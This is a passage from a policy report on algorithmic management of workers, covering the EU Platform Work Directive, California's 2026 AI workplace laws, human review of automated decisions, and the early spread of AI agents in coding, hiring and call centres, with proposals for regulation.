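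These bans would not catch every abuse. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo because its system reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). A system that treats all absences alike can punish strikers without predicting a strike. Other parts of the directive might catch it, since platforms must evaluate the effects of their systems, including on equal treatment, at least every two years.

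Platforms must also tell workers which main factors their software uses and how much each one counts. They must do this by the first working day and again before any change that affects working conditions. The directive applies this duty to decisions that software "supports" as well as to fully automated ones. The Amsterdam appeal court had limited Uber drivers' right to an explanation to fully automated decisions.

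Only a human may restrict, suspend or close an account. The staff who oversee the software must have the training and authority to overrule it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Uber has argued for letting software make quick temporary suspensions, but under these rules someone must be on duty to decide them.

The right to review adds deadlines. Suppose a platform closes a courier's account on 1 March for suspected fraud. The courier must have written reasons by the day the closure takes effect, and can discuss them with a contact person at the company. If the courier asks for a review on 10 March, the platform has until 24 March to reply in writing. But if the closure violated the courier's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of the original decision, by 15 March. On a literal reading, the deadline for correcting a mistake can therefore pass before the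 deadline for answering the complaint. If the platform can no longer correct the decision, it owes the courier compensation.

The directive does not give the right to review to freelancers who count as business users under a 2019 regulation on online marketplaces. Regulators can fine breaches of the rules on software and data up to the GDPR's higher limit, which is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is more.

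### Four countries out of 27

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to the Hungarian news report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consulting unions and employers or had published a plan. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive.

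The countries where the best-known cases took place are among those running late. The Dutch government did not publish a draft law until 29 June, according to Eurofound (2026). France's labour minister said in advance that the country would miss the deadline. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark.

The delay in Germany is partly over how much the law should do. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, urged the government to present a bill and suggested requiring food-delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports that idea because many couriers work for subcontractors. The directive requires equal protection for subcontracted couriers but lets each country decide how to provide it.

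Until their country implements the directive, couriers generally cannot enforce it against a private company, because a directive binds governments. They can still use the GDPR, which applies directly. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for being late with a directive on whistleblowers. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions warn some countries plan to use the implementation to weaken existing labour law. The directive forbids using it as grounds for reducing platform workers' existing protection, but someone would have to go to court to enforce that.

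### What other employees still lack

The directive does not cover warehouse pickers or bank clerks, who have to rely on the GDPR, the AI Act (the EU's general law on artificial intelligence) and national law.

The GDPR covers any software that processes personal data, whether or not it is AI. But Aloisi and De Stefano point out that an employer can comply with the GDPR and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. The French ruling on Amazon, for example, did not limit the pace of work.

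The AI Act classifies certain AI systems used in employment as high-risk, but places most of the duties on the companies that make them. An employer who uses one only has to inform workers beforehand and ensure human oversight, according to *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A separate ban on AI that infers workers' emotions has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

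The Act also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, such as "Warn anyone whose scanner has been idle for ten minutes." A rule like this can get someone fired as easily as a machine-learning model can. The Platform Work Directive covers such software because it regulates "automated" systems of any kind.

| | GDPR | AI Act | Platform Work Directive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
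| Workers covered | All | Those under certain AI systems | Those who work through a platform |
| Simple rule-based software | Yes, if it uses personal data | No | Yes |
| Dismissal by software | Right to object if no human took part, with exceptions | Human oversight | A human must decide |
| Pace of work | No limit | No limit | No "undue pressure" on platform employees |

### The Quality Jobs Act

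The Commission's planned Quality Jobs Act could give ordinary employees some of the protections the directive gives couriers. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management among five areas for action, and mentions making automated decisions more transparent and protecting employees from excessive monitoring. A September notice, reproduced in Europalov's *(Under forberedelse) Quality Jobs Act* (2026), calls for fair working conditions "for any type of contract and across sectors".

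The proposal had still not appeared on 30 November 2026. Aloisi and De Stefano reported that day that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president responsible, hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December. *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, says the Commission had not confirmed whether there would be one directive or several separate laws.

If the act includes rights to information and human review, we will have better evidence of their origins than we have for most of the monitoring practices. In Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026), David Espinosa Gutiérrez of the union federation UNI Europa praises the Platform Work Directive's safeguards and asks for common rules in all sectors. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked for a directive on algorithmic management at work, covering transparency, human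 oversight and data protection. But some of these protections began outside courier work. The Platform Work Directive took its consultation rules from a 2002 law for ordinary employees, and many of its data rules build on the GDPR.

BusinessEurope, which represents employers at EU level, told the Commission that European jobs are generally good and warned that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness. Unions worry that the Commission will settle for guidance. In a statement published by industriAll Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation demands binding law and complains that the Commission often lists non-legislative options. Pape's briefing leaves open whether the Commission will propose new measures in all five areas.

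### California's path from warehouses to other workplaces

California started with warehouse quotas. Since January 2022, its law AB 701 has required large warehouse employers to give each worker a written description of any quota and of the penalty for missing it. Employers may not enforce a quota that keeps people from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. A worker who thinks a quota does this can ask for a copy of it and for the last 90 days of their own speed data. The law sets no maximum pace. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon later passed their own warehouse quota laws.

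In 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. The fine was $100 for each of 59,017 violations. Amazon appealed and said it had no fixed quotas, because it judged people partly by comparison with their colleagues. A target that depends on colleagues' speed is difficult for any quota law to cover, because it is hard to write down in advance but can push people just as hard as a fixed number.

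On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on AI at work that are not confined to warehouses. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored or co-sponsored all of them, summarises them as follows:

- SB 947 bans employers from using AI to discipline or fire workers without human oversight and corroborating data.
- SB 951 requires employers to give workers more information about layoffs caused by AI, and tells a state agency to study AI's effect on hiring.
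- AB 1883 bans the use of AI surveillance to recognise, infer or predict workers' emotional states, or to collect data from their nervous systems.
- AB 1331 bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms.

SB 947 is the closest to the European rules. If an AI system in a warehouse flagged a picker as too slow and recommended a warning, the employer could not issue it on that basis alone, according to the federation's description. Someone would have to examine the case, and other information would have to support the recommendation, such as a supervisor's own observation. If the supervisor found that a conveyor belt had stopped, the employer should not issue the warning.

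The requirement for corroborating data could matter more than the requirement for human oversight, because a manager can approve a recommendation in a second, while finding independent support for it takes some work. But the data requirement will change little if a second report drawn from the same scanner records counts as independent.

Newsom had vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in 2025. He agreed that such software could harm workers but objected that the bill would have required businesses to notify workers about even the most innocuous tools. I think he was partly right, because a shop that uses software to schedule shifts poses much less risk than a company that fires people by algorithm. But workers who are never told about a system will struggle to notice when it has treated them unfairly.

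The Chamber of Commerce and the technology industry fought the 2026 bills too. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a supporter of the bills who says the campaign against them cost millions of dollars. Merchant notes that some of the bills are narrow and that legislators scaled others down to get them passed. Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made public employers give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members, and another that would have protected nurses who challenge unsafe uses of AI. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center still called the package "a breakthrough moment in tech policy".

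It is unclear how much of this came from Europe. AB 1883 and the Platform Work Directive both ban the tracking of emotions, and the directive came first, but California's unions had their own reasons to want such a ban.

### Whether reviewers overrule the software

The directive and SB 947 both rely on people to catch the software's mistakes. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. So some platforms do reverse decisions when workers challenge them, though often presumably after the worker has lost income. The figures are self-reported and don't establish how many of the other deactivations were justified.

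Having a person check the decision before it takes effect would be better for workers, but only if the reviewer sometimes disagrees. In Poland, job centres used software from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. It is more likely that clerks had little time or reason to question the software than that it was right almost every time.

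Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They used a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, and for a while a technical fault produced wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. The staff had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's history, so they could compare the score with other information.

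The contrast between the two cases fits what happened at Uber and Amazon, although neither case involves an employer disciplining its own staff. Uber's reviewers had mostly not spoken to the drivers, whereas the Amazon managers who overrode staffing software knew their own areas and would have had to deal with any shortages. Reviewers seem to correct software when they have information it lacks and a reason to use it.

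The directive deals with part of this by giving reviewers authority, training and protection from punishment, and by requiring "sufficient human resources". It does not require reviewers to hear the worker's side before closing an account, though that was the one thing that persuaded the Amsterdam court in the fourth driver's case. SB 947's requirement for corroborating data may come closer to that, if regulators and courts interpret it strictly.

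### How long the rules took

The delay between a practice and the first rule against it depends on the dates chosen. Each delay below runs from the first year in which one of this report's sources documents the practice on a large scale to the first binding rule aimed at that particular use. These delays are minimums, because the practices may be older than the evidence for them.

| Practice | Documented by | First specific rule | Delay |
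| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Using computer records to judge American office staff | 1987 | SB 947, signed in 2026 | 39 years |
| Scanner-based quotas in American warehouses | 2011 | AB 701, in force in 2022 | About 10 years |
| Deactivation by software on EU platforms | 2018 | Platform Work Directive, due in 2026 | 8 years |

The first row runs from the Office of Technology Assessment's study to California's SB 947. That end date may be too early, because SB 947 restricts the use of AI to discipline people and may not cover a simple count of calls or keystrokes. The starting point for warehouses is September 2011, when an investigation by the Pennsylvania newspaper The Morning Call described hourly targets at an Amazon warehouse near Allentown. The third date is the first year covered by the Dutch fine against Uber.

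Counting the GDPR would reduce the delay in the last row to almost nothing, because its limits on automated decisions have applied since May 2018. But the Dutch regulator did not fine Uber until August 2026, so drivers still waited about eight years.

Office staff waited longest for rules about software, although they were employees and the other two rows included self-employed drivers and agency workers. Weaker protection at work does not seem to mean a longer wait, though three cases are too few to establish a pattern. Lawsuits, unions and press coverage supported drivers and warehouse workers, while office monitoring attracted less attention for most of that time.

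The EU's procedures account for much of the directive's delay. The Commission proposed it in December 2021, the EU adopted it in October 2024, and governments then had two years to implement it. If the Commission proposes the Quality Jobs Act in December 2026 and the process takes as long, its rules will apply to ordinary employers around the end of 2031.

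## AI agents: where they were adopted first and what the earlier cases predict

Programmers, who are expensive to replace, were the first people to use AI agents on a large scale. Doctorow's adoption curve would instead suggest that agents start among people with little power. But programmers direct the agents they use, whereas companies now also use agents to question job applicants. The largest experiment so far involved people seeking entry-level call-centre jobs in the Philippines.

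### Agents by sector

The AI company Anthropic, whose Claude models other companies build into their own products, sampled 998,481 "tool calls" for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running a program or looking up a record. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and online retail each accounted for no more than a few per cent.

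This count probably overstates software's lead, because a coding agent takes many actions to finish one job. Suppose one agent takes 200 actions to fix a bug and another takes four to answer a customer. Software would then account for 98% of the actions, even though each agent did one job. The sample also covers only Anthropic's customers and dates from late 2025 and early 2026.

Health and finance do appear in the data. Claude rated groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy, or how far the agent acted without explicit instructions. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2, which suggests that the agents worked much like a search tool. Trading cryptocurrency scored 7.7, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

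Ease of checking explains the early adoption of AI agents in software better than weak regulation does. Programmers can find many of an agent's mistakes with little effort by running its code. In law, medicine or finance, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it, which Anthropic suggests could slow adoption.

Coding agents have spread further since then. Anthropic reported that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025. At Google, AI generated 25% of new code in October 2024, 50% a year later and 75% by the time of a report quoted by Human Progress. Human developers reviewed the AI-generated code.

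Most of these agents reach firms through a supplier, but an employee can also bring one in. OpenClaw, a free open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in late 2025, runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. If given permission, it can read email, open files and run programs. Someone who installs it to sort personal messages may later connect it to a work account, where it would handle the firm's data even though the firm had not bought or approved it.

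None of the four carriers in the earlier cases works like this. An employer has to choose bossware, or at least own it, but an agent that saves employees time can spread because they adopt it themselves. Employees are unlikely to install an agent that disciplines them, however, so this route probably brings in tools for doing work rather than for managing people.

### How much people still steer

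AI completed 91.3% of code changes at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind as of September 2026, according to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. But only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add finished changes to the shared code) counted as fully autonomous. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the AI or rewrote important parts.

"Fully autonomous" covers requests with fewer than three rounds of human instruction, so a request can still count if a programmer describes the task and corrects the agent once. The 88.1%, on the other hand, includes both an engineer who rewrote the core of a program and one who typed a third short instruction.

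It also matters which decisions people keep. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how employees progress at the company. New staff carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as repairing an export button. With experience, they are given a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down, and choose the method themselves. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. An agent could write almost all of a company's code while people still made every decision about which problems to work on.

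People supervise an agent differently as they get used to it. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from checking every step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, though they may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

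Half of Claude Code's turns end within about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in October 2025. Among Anthropic's other customers, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude classified these actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

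### An AI interviewer in the Philippines

Hiring is part of a manager's job, and an agent can now do some of it. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company owned by the call-centre group Teleperformance (TP). PSG received 70,884 applications for customer service jobs with 43 client companies. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in hiring, reports that 67,056 of these were eligible and entered a random draw.

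One group of applicants spoke to a human recruiter, another spoke to an AI voice agent called Anna, and a third could choose between them. Anna told applicants that it was an AI, then followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and asked its own follow-up questions. Everyone then took a test of language and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed each applicant's interview and test before deciding whether to make an offer. The main comparison leaves out the group that could choose and covers 53,660 applications.

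| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Interview was "comprehensive" | 39% | 42% |
| Applicant reported gender discrimination | 5.98% | 3.30% |

Applicants in the AI group received about ten more offers per 1,000 applicants, an increase of 12% over the human recruiters' rate. They were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to stay at least a month, partly because more of them received offers. Among people who accepted an offer, the AI group's advantage was 6% on each measure. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* also reports that workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

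PSG's recruiters had expected the opposite. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that about 60% predicted lower-quality interviews and about half thought people hired this way would be less likely to stay. When applicants had a choice, 78% picked the AI, and applicants with lower test scores were more likely to do so. In the AI group, however, 5% ended the interview because they did not want to speak to a machine, and 7% of interviews had technical problems.

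The researchers think consistency is the AI's main advantage. Different recruiters conducting the same interview cover different topics, which makes applicants harder to compare. Anna asked about more of the required topics and returned to any the applicant skipped.

Some of the difference may come from the recruiters, who had conducted the human interviews they reviewed but not Anna's. They may judge an applicant more generously from a record than after an awkward conversation. More generous judgments would not easily explain why the people hired after Anna's interviews stayed longer. But recruiters also gave more weight to the language test when Anna had done the interview, which may have improved their choices.

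After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid post as PSG's chief AI economist and renewed the research partnership for five years. The company had no role in the analysis, and the researchers registered the experiment in advance. But the result comes from one company, one country and one kind of job, so it needs repeating elsewhere.

The human decision at the end was probably more than a formality. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews as the human ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. But in Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025), Jabarian confirms that applicants interviewed by Anna did not speak to a human at any later stage. The whole process would therefore have looked automated to the 90% who got no offer.

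### Whether the practice moved on

TP was already selling Anna when the results came out. TP (2025) announced it in June 2025 as a product for staffing organisations, and in August TP's *Anna AI* (2025) also marketed it to employers and healthcare organisations. A vendor that had used the practice on call-centre applicants was therefore offering it to hospitals within months. The marketing doesn't show how many hospitals bought it. TP also advertises up to four times as many hires, far more than the experiment found.

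Other companies now use similar agents. Adecco (2026), a large staffing company, had counted 1.2 million exchanges between candidates and its agents in ten countries by June 2026, though an exchange may be much shorter than an interview. Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* bases its headline figure on a survey of 1,200 American workers. Greenhouse sells hiring software, and its respondents may apply for more jobs online than most people do. Fortune (2026) reports that the share had risen by 13% in six months and that some candidates abandon applications that require an AI interview.

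These figures show that AI interviews are spreading, but not that Adecco or Greenhouse's customers learned from PSG. Several recruiters with too many applicants could easily have had the same idea. Jabarian worked in the Philippines because the research needed a company that would use AI in a market with a very high volume of hiring. Entry-level applicants have little power to refuse an interview format, but there are also a great many of them, and it is unclear from this case which of these explains the early adoption of AI interviews.

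### Recorded work as training data

In April 2026 Meta told American employees that it was installing software on their work computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take some screenshots, according to Fortune (2026). Bossware collects the same kinds of data. Meta said it wanted to train AI agents, because its models still had trouble with basic operations such as drop-down menus. A spokesperson said the recordings were not for surveillance or performance reviews, according to Heise's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*.

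Recordings like these, which staff produce by doing their jobs, are useful as training data because they pair what was on the screen with what the person did next. A model trained on many such pairs can learn to predict the next click in a similar situation, and an agent can then make that click.

Meta has been fairly open about its plans for agents. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff in a memo that agents would one day "primarily do the work" while people guided and checked them, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. TechRadar's *Simply by doing their daily work* notes that the recording began just before reports of layoffs. But agents still struggled with drop-down menus at the time, so they are unlikely to have caused layoffs in the same weeks.

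Meta recorded its office staff's keystrokes because their skills were worth copying, which is almost the opposite of monitoring workers because they are too weak to object. The case partly resembles what Doctorow predicted for Amazon's programmers, but he expected the monitoring to be used for discipline.

Monitoring can also prepare a job for automation by recording performance as numbers. A call centre with years of handling times and customer ratings can give some calls to an AI agent and compare its results with those of staff. A hospice would find it much harder to compare an agent with a chaplain. But faults in the measures can make the agent look better than it is. A chatbot that ends conversations quickly will have a good handling time even when customers have to call again.

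Call centres are now losing jobs. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year over year for eight quarters in a row, after 62 quarterly readings with no such fall. The outsourcing company TP is aiming for €150 to 170 million in annual savings from AI and other cost cuts. The head of TaskUs, another outsourcing company, has said agents could reduce the cost of customer support by 25 to 50%.

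In middle-income countries, call-centre employment moved in line with other office employment until ChatGPT was released in late 2022, then stalled or shrank while other office employment kept growing. A general slump is therefore an unlikely explanation, and AI is a likely one. The figures don't show whether monitoring data played a part, because a company can buy a general-purpose chatbot without having recorded its own staff.

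The decline started in high-income countries, the reverse of the order that the adoption curve predicts, because employers save the most by replacing the workers who cost the most. Employers who want tighter control may instead start with workers who can't object.

In the Philippines, by contrast, the outsourcing industry, which includes IT and back-office work as well as call centres, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that labour is easier to trade between countries when AI makes language easier to trade. If that is right, AI could remove a job in Ohio and create one in Manila, at least until agents are good enough to do both jobs. The same article quotes researchers who think people keep these jobs because of AI's weaknesses.

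### Five predictions and how to test them

*Employers will hand over single functions long before whole management jobs.* PSG automated the interview but not the hiring decision, and only about 2% of workers in the European Commission's AIM-WORK survey faced every type of software control. A repeat of that survey in 2028 could refute the prediction if the 2% had grown to 15% while software that only schedules or only monitors had hardly spread. That would mean employers were adopting complete systems.

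*Agents that manage people will mostly arrive in products from vendors that serve several sectors.* Fleet management systems, Microsoft 365 and Anna all support this prediction. It would be wrong if purchasing records showed that hospitals, banks and retailers had mostly built their own agents or bought them from specialists with no customers in other sectors. Finding that two products use the same underlying model would not be enough to confirm it, since a model from one supplier can run very different systems.

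*Human approval will become a formality where the reviewer sees only what the software provides.* This happened with Uber's fraud checks and in Poland's job centres. Experienced Claude Code users also approve more actions automatically, but they interrupt more too. Approving code is also different from approving someone's dismissal. By contrast, PSG's recruiters had a full interview as well as a separate test score, and seem to have used both.

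A low rate of overruled decisions would not confirm the prediction, because the software may usually be right. An employer could test it by deliberately repeating what happened by accident at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County. Each year, it could mix 20 plainly wrong recommendations with the real ones and cancel any that reviewers approved before they affected anyone. If reviewers with no other information still caught 18 of the 20 after two years, the prediction would have failed. If they caught five, their approval would be worth very little.

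*Recordings made to train agents will end up in decisions about the people recorded.* Lorry firms bought logging devices for safety but also used them to manage drivers, and Microsoft turned records of ordinary office work into scores. Meta says it will not use its recordings this way. Court cases, regulators' inspections or outside audits should eventually show whether it kept its word. This prediction would look wrong if, by 2029, several companies with such programmes had kept the recordings out of appraisals and dismissals.

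*Agents that judge people will reach those with little bargaining power first.* The evidence for this is weaker than for the other four predictions. The applicants in the Philippines and most of the history of couriers and claimants support it, but clerks in Europe report more algorithmic management than cleaners do. Surveys of job applicants could test the prediction if they recorded the kind of job and the date of the first AI interview. It would fail if people applying to be lawyers or senior managers were interviewed by AI as early and as often as people applying to shops and call centres.

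### Where agents differ from earlier software

Uber's software matched drivers with passengers and was no use to hospitals, so other companies had to build the nursing apps, which took several years. A general-purpose model needs only new instructions and access to different tools to take on a different kind of work. In the same few months, Anthropic's customers used its models to retrieve medical records, triage customer complaints and move chemicals around a laboratory, though some or all of these tasks may have been simulated.

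This weakens any forecast that treats one sector as an early warning for another. If couriers, nurses and bank clerks all get agents in the same year, nobody has time to learn from the couriers' experience. It will also make migration between sectors harder to prove, since adoption dates will no longer show which sector came first. But although models are available everywhere, their use is still uneven, and nearly half of the agent activity that Anthropic measured was in one industry.

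A few companies supply most of the leading models, so a single design choice can affect many workplaces. Claude Code, for example, asks for approval before each action unless the user changes the setting, and most new users leave it that way. Suppliers can also change a product for everyone quickly. Microsoft removed users' names from Productivity Score for every customer a week after a critic's post, and a supplier could add harmful features just as quickly. Open-source agents such as OpenClaw limit this power, because their users can change the code and often the underlying model.

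The largest difference from the earlier cases is that agents may take over the work itself. Uber's software controlled drivers because Uber needed them to drive. An employer whose agent can answer most calls needs fewer people, and those who remain have less power to refuse new monitoring. Protections in the earlier cases, such as a right to human review before dismissal, mostly concern how a company treats its workers, so they do little for someone whose job the company eliminates.

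Job losses in call centres are modest so far, at 5.3% in nearly three years, but they are serious for the people involved. Among former call-centre workers in middle-income countries who moved to another job, only 10.8% reached technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rose. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

### Slow hospitals and early armies

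Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect agents to spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. Better models speed up the first step, but organisations still must change their routines, train staff and satisfy regulators. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around electric motors.

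The essay argues that this delay is longest in safety-critical work, where many prediction tools still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. One of its examples is a product meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did much worse in practice than its developer had claimed. A hospital that has been through this will probably test the next product for longer. Anthropic's figures are compatible with this argument, since agents are most common where people can easily check the results.

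Armed forces do not fit this view well, because they do dangerous work under strict rules and yet have often adopted AI early. In 2017 the US Defense Department began using machine learning to identify objects in drone footage, under a programme called Project Maven. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, partly to develop AI agents for its work. A month later, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to US federal agencies for $1. The contracts and discounts show that a heavily regulated institution can be among the first customers, but not how much these organisations let an agent decide.

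Asking whom the rules protect makes the two positions easier to reconcile. An army has detailed rules on procurement, secrecy and the use of force, but its soldiers and the people it watches have few of the rights on the checklist for weakly regulated sectors. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Welfare offices similarly had strict rules on granting benefits but few on whom they could investigate.

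Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore more convincing for particular tasks than for whole sectors. A hospital may spend years testing an agent that recommends treatment, because patients could die and the hospital would be liable. It has much less reason to wait before using one to interview cleaners, fill shifts or answer questions about bills. In 2025, TP was already offering healthcare organisations its AI interviewer, which a hospital could buy without a clinical trial.

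## Where early rules for AI agents could have most effect

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with regulating new technology. A technology is easy to change early on, when people cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are visible, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma.

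In 1987, American policymakers were advised to wait for better data on office monitoring. California's first rule against discipline by AI alone came 39 years later. Regulators did act on logging devices for lorries, but the fall in crashes they expected did not appear at small firms.

There are decades of evidence on the effects of software that times people's work, and more recent evidence on software that sets their pay or closes their accounts. Rules on using AI agents for these purposes can rely on that evidence, even though the agents are new. These effects are much easier to foresee than the number of jobs agents will replace, which nobody knows.

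### Eight places to intervene

The options differ in whom they bind, how early they act and how well similar measures worked before.

| Measure | Whom it binds | When it acts | What earlier cases show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules for the first sectors to adopt | Employers in those sectors | Usually after visible harm | Warehouse quota laws took about ten years, then spread to four more states |
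| Rules for one function, such as dismissal | All employers | Before most of them have agents | EU limits on automated decisions date from 2018, but enforcement was slow |
| Public purchasing and funding | Public bodies, suppliers and funded providers | Before a contract | A funding condition brought electronic visit logs to American home care |
| Duties on vendors | Software companies | Before a sale | Microsoft removed names from its productivity score for every customer |
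| Consultation | Employers and staff representatives | Before installation | Amsterdam went ahead with its welfare model over claimants' objections |
| Technical defaults | Suppliers and users of agents | At set-up | Lorry firms bought devices that recorded far more than the law required |
| Liability and insurance | Whoever must pay for harm | After harm, though the threat works earlier | Nurses won back pay years after the work |
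| Conditions on model releases | A few AI developers | Before anyone can use the model | No close equivalent |

Rules for particular functions look most promising because they reach every employer. Purchasing terms and consultation complement them because both apply while an employer can still decide against a system. Release conditions apply earliest, but they have the least to do with how employers treat their staff.

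### Sectors and functions

A rule for the first sector to adopt agents would mostly cover programming, which accounted for nearly half of the agent activity that Anthropic measured. Regulators would learn little from it about dismissal or pay. Recruitment would be a more useful starting point, because agents already interview people who need work.

Sector rules are easier to pass when the harm is visible and the workers are organised, as in warehouses. But they give companies a reason to argue that they belong to a different sector. Uber argued that taxi law didn't apply to it, and the nursing apps argued the same about the rules for staffing agencies. General-purpose agents can also reach several sectors in the time it takes to write a law for one.

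A rule about a function avoids that argument. A law requiring a person to examine the evidence before a dismissal applies whether the employer is a bank or a courier company. California's SB 947 takes this approach but, like the EU's AI Act, may not cover software that only follows fixed rules.

Rules based on function also need someone to enforce them. A new law on agents could take as long to have an effect as the GDPR did in Uber's case if regulators have few inspectors and workers can't see the records.

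### Public money and duties on vendors

A public body can set conditions without waiting for a new law, by refusing to buy products that fail them. A contract that required repeatable results and access for auditors might have exposed the faults in Nissewaard's welfare fraud algorithm before it affected anyone.

Governments can influence more organisations through funding than through purchasing. The US government used funding to make states log home care visits electronically. It could presumably use the same pressure to protect workers, for example by paying only for scheduling software that lets staff see and correct their records. The home care rule is also a warning, because it spread monitoring to poorly paid carers.

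A buyer's bargaining power helps workers only if the buyer wants to protect them. A hospital buying an agent to cut staff costs may negotiate hard over price and patient data while leaving decisions about discipline to its managers. California's public-sector unions may also hear of such a purchase too late to object, because Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that would have given them advance notice.

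Rules for vendors reach many employers at once. They work well for features the vendor controls, such as whether a product shows individuals' names or records their keystrokes by default, but less well for settings the customer chooses, such as how many minutes without typing count as idle time.

Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to remain responsible when an outside vendor supplies the software, and vendors to be responsible for flawed systems too. They also propose a duty to suspend harmful systems, which would help workers who are likely to win their cases eventually but would lose months of income first.

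### Consultation while the design is still open

Aloisi and De Stefano argue that telling staff about a system shortly before installing it gives them no real influence. By then the employer has usually signed a contract and may have promised savings to its board.

*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025), an OECD working paper, studied what holding talks earlier might achieve. Its experiment in three German manufacturing firms used a simulated algorithmic management system in which design changes affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design that they believed would keep the firm's productivity gains and improve the jobs.

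Aloisi and De Stefano go too far in summarising this as proof that consultation preserved productivity and improved job quality. The participants were judging a simulation, and their judgments are weaker evidence than output and working conditions measured over several months. German works councils also have legal powers that staff elsewhere lack. Milanez calls for studies with more people, sectors and countries.

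The best numbers on bargaining come from a U.S. survey reported in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026). In January and February 2025, YouGov asked 1,634 union members whether their contracts required the employer to do any of six things about electronic monitoring or automated tracking.

About 38% of members reported at least one such provision, usually only one or two. The most common, reported by 23%, was notice before the employer introduces a new tool. Members also reported that the employer had to explain how it would use the data (18%) and that they had a right to correct the data (12%).

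But 42% did not know what their contract said. If everyone else answered correctly, the true share whose contract had at least one provision could be anywhere from 38% to 80%. Members are also unlikely to benefit much from a right they don't know about.

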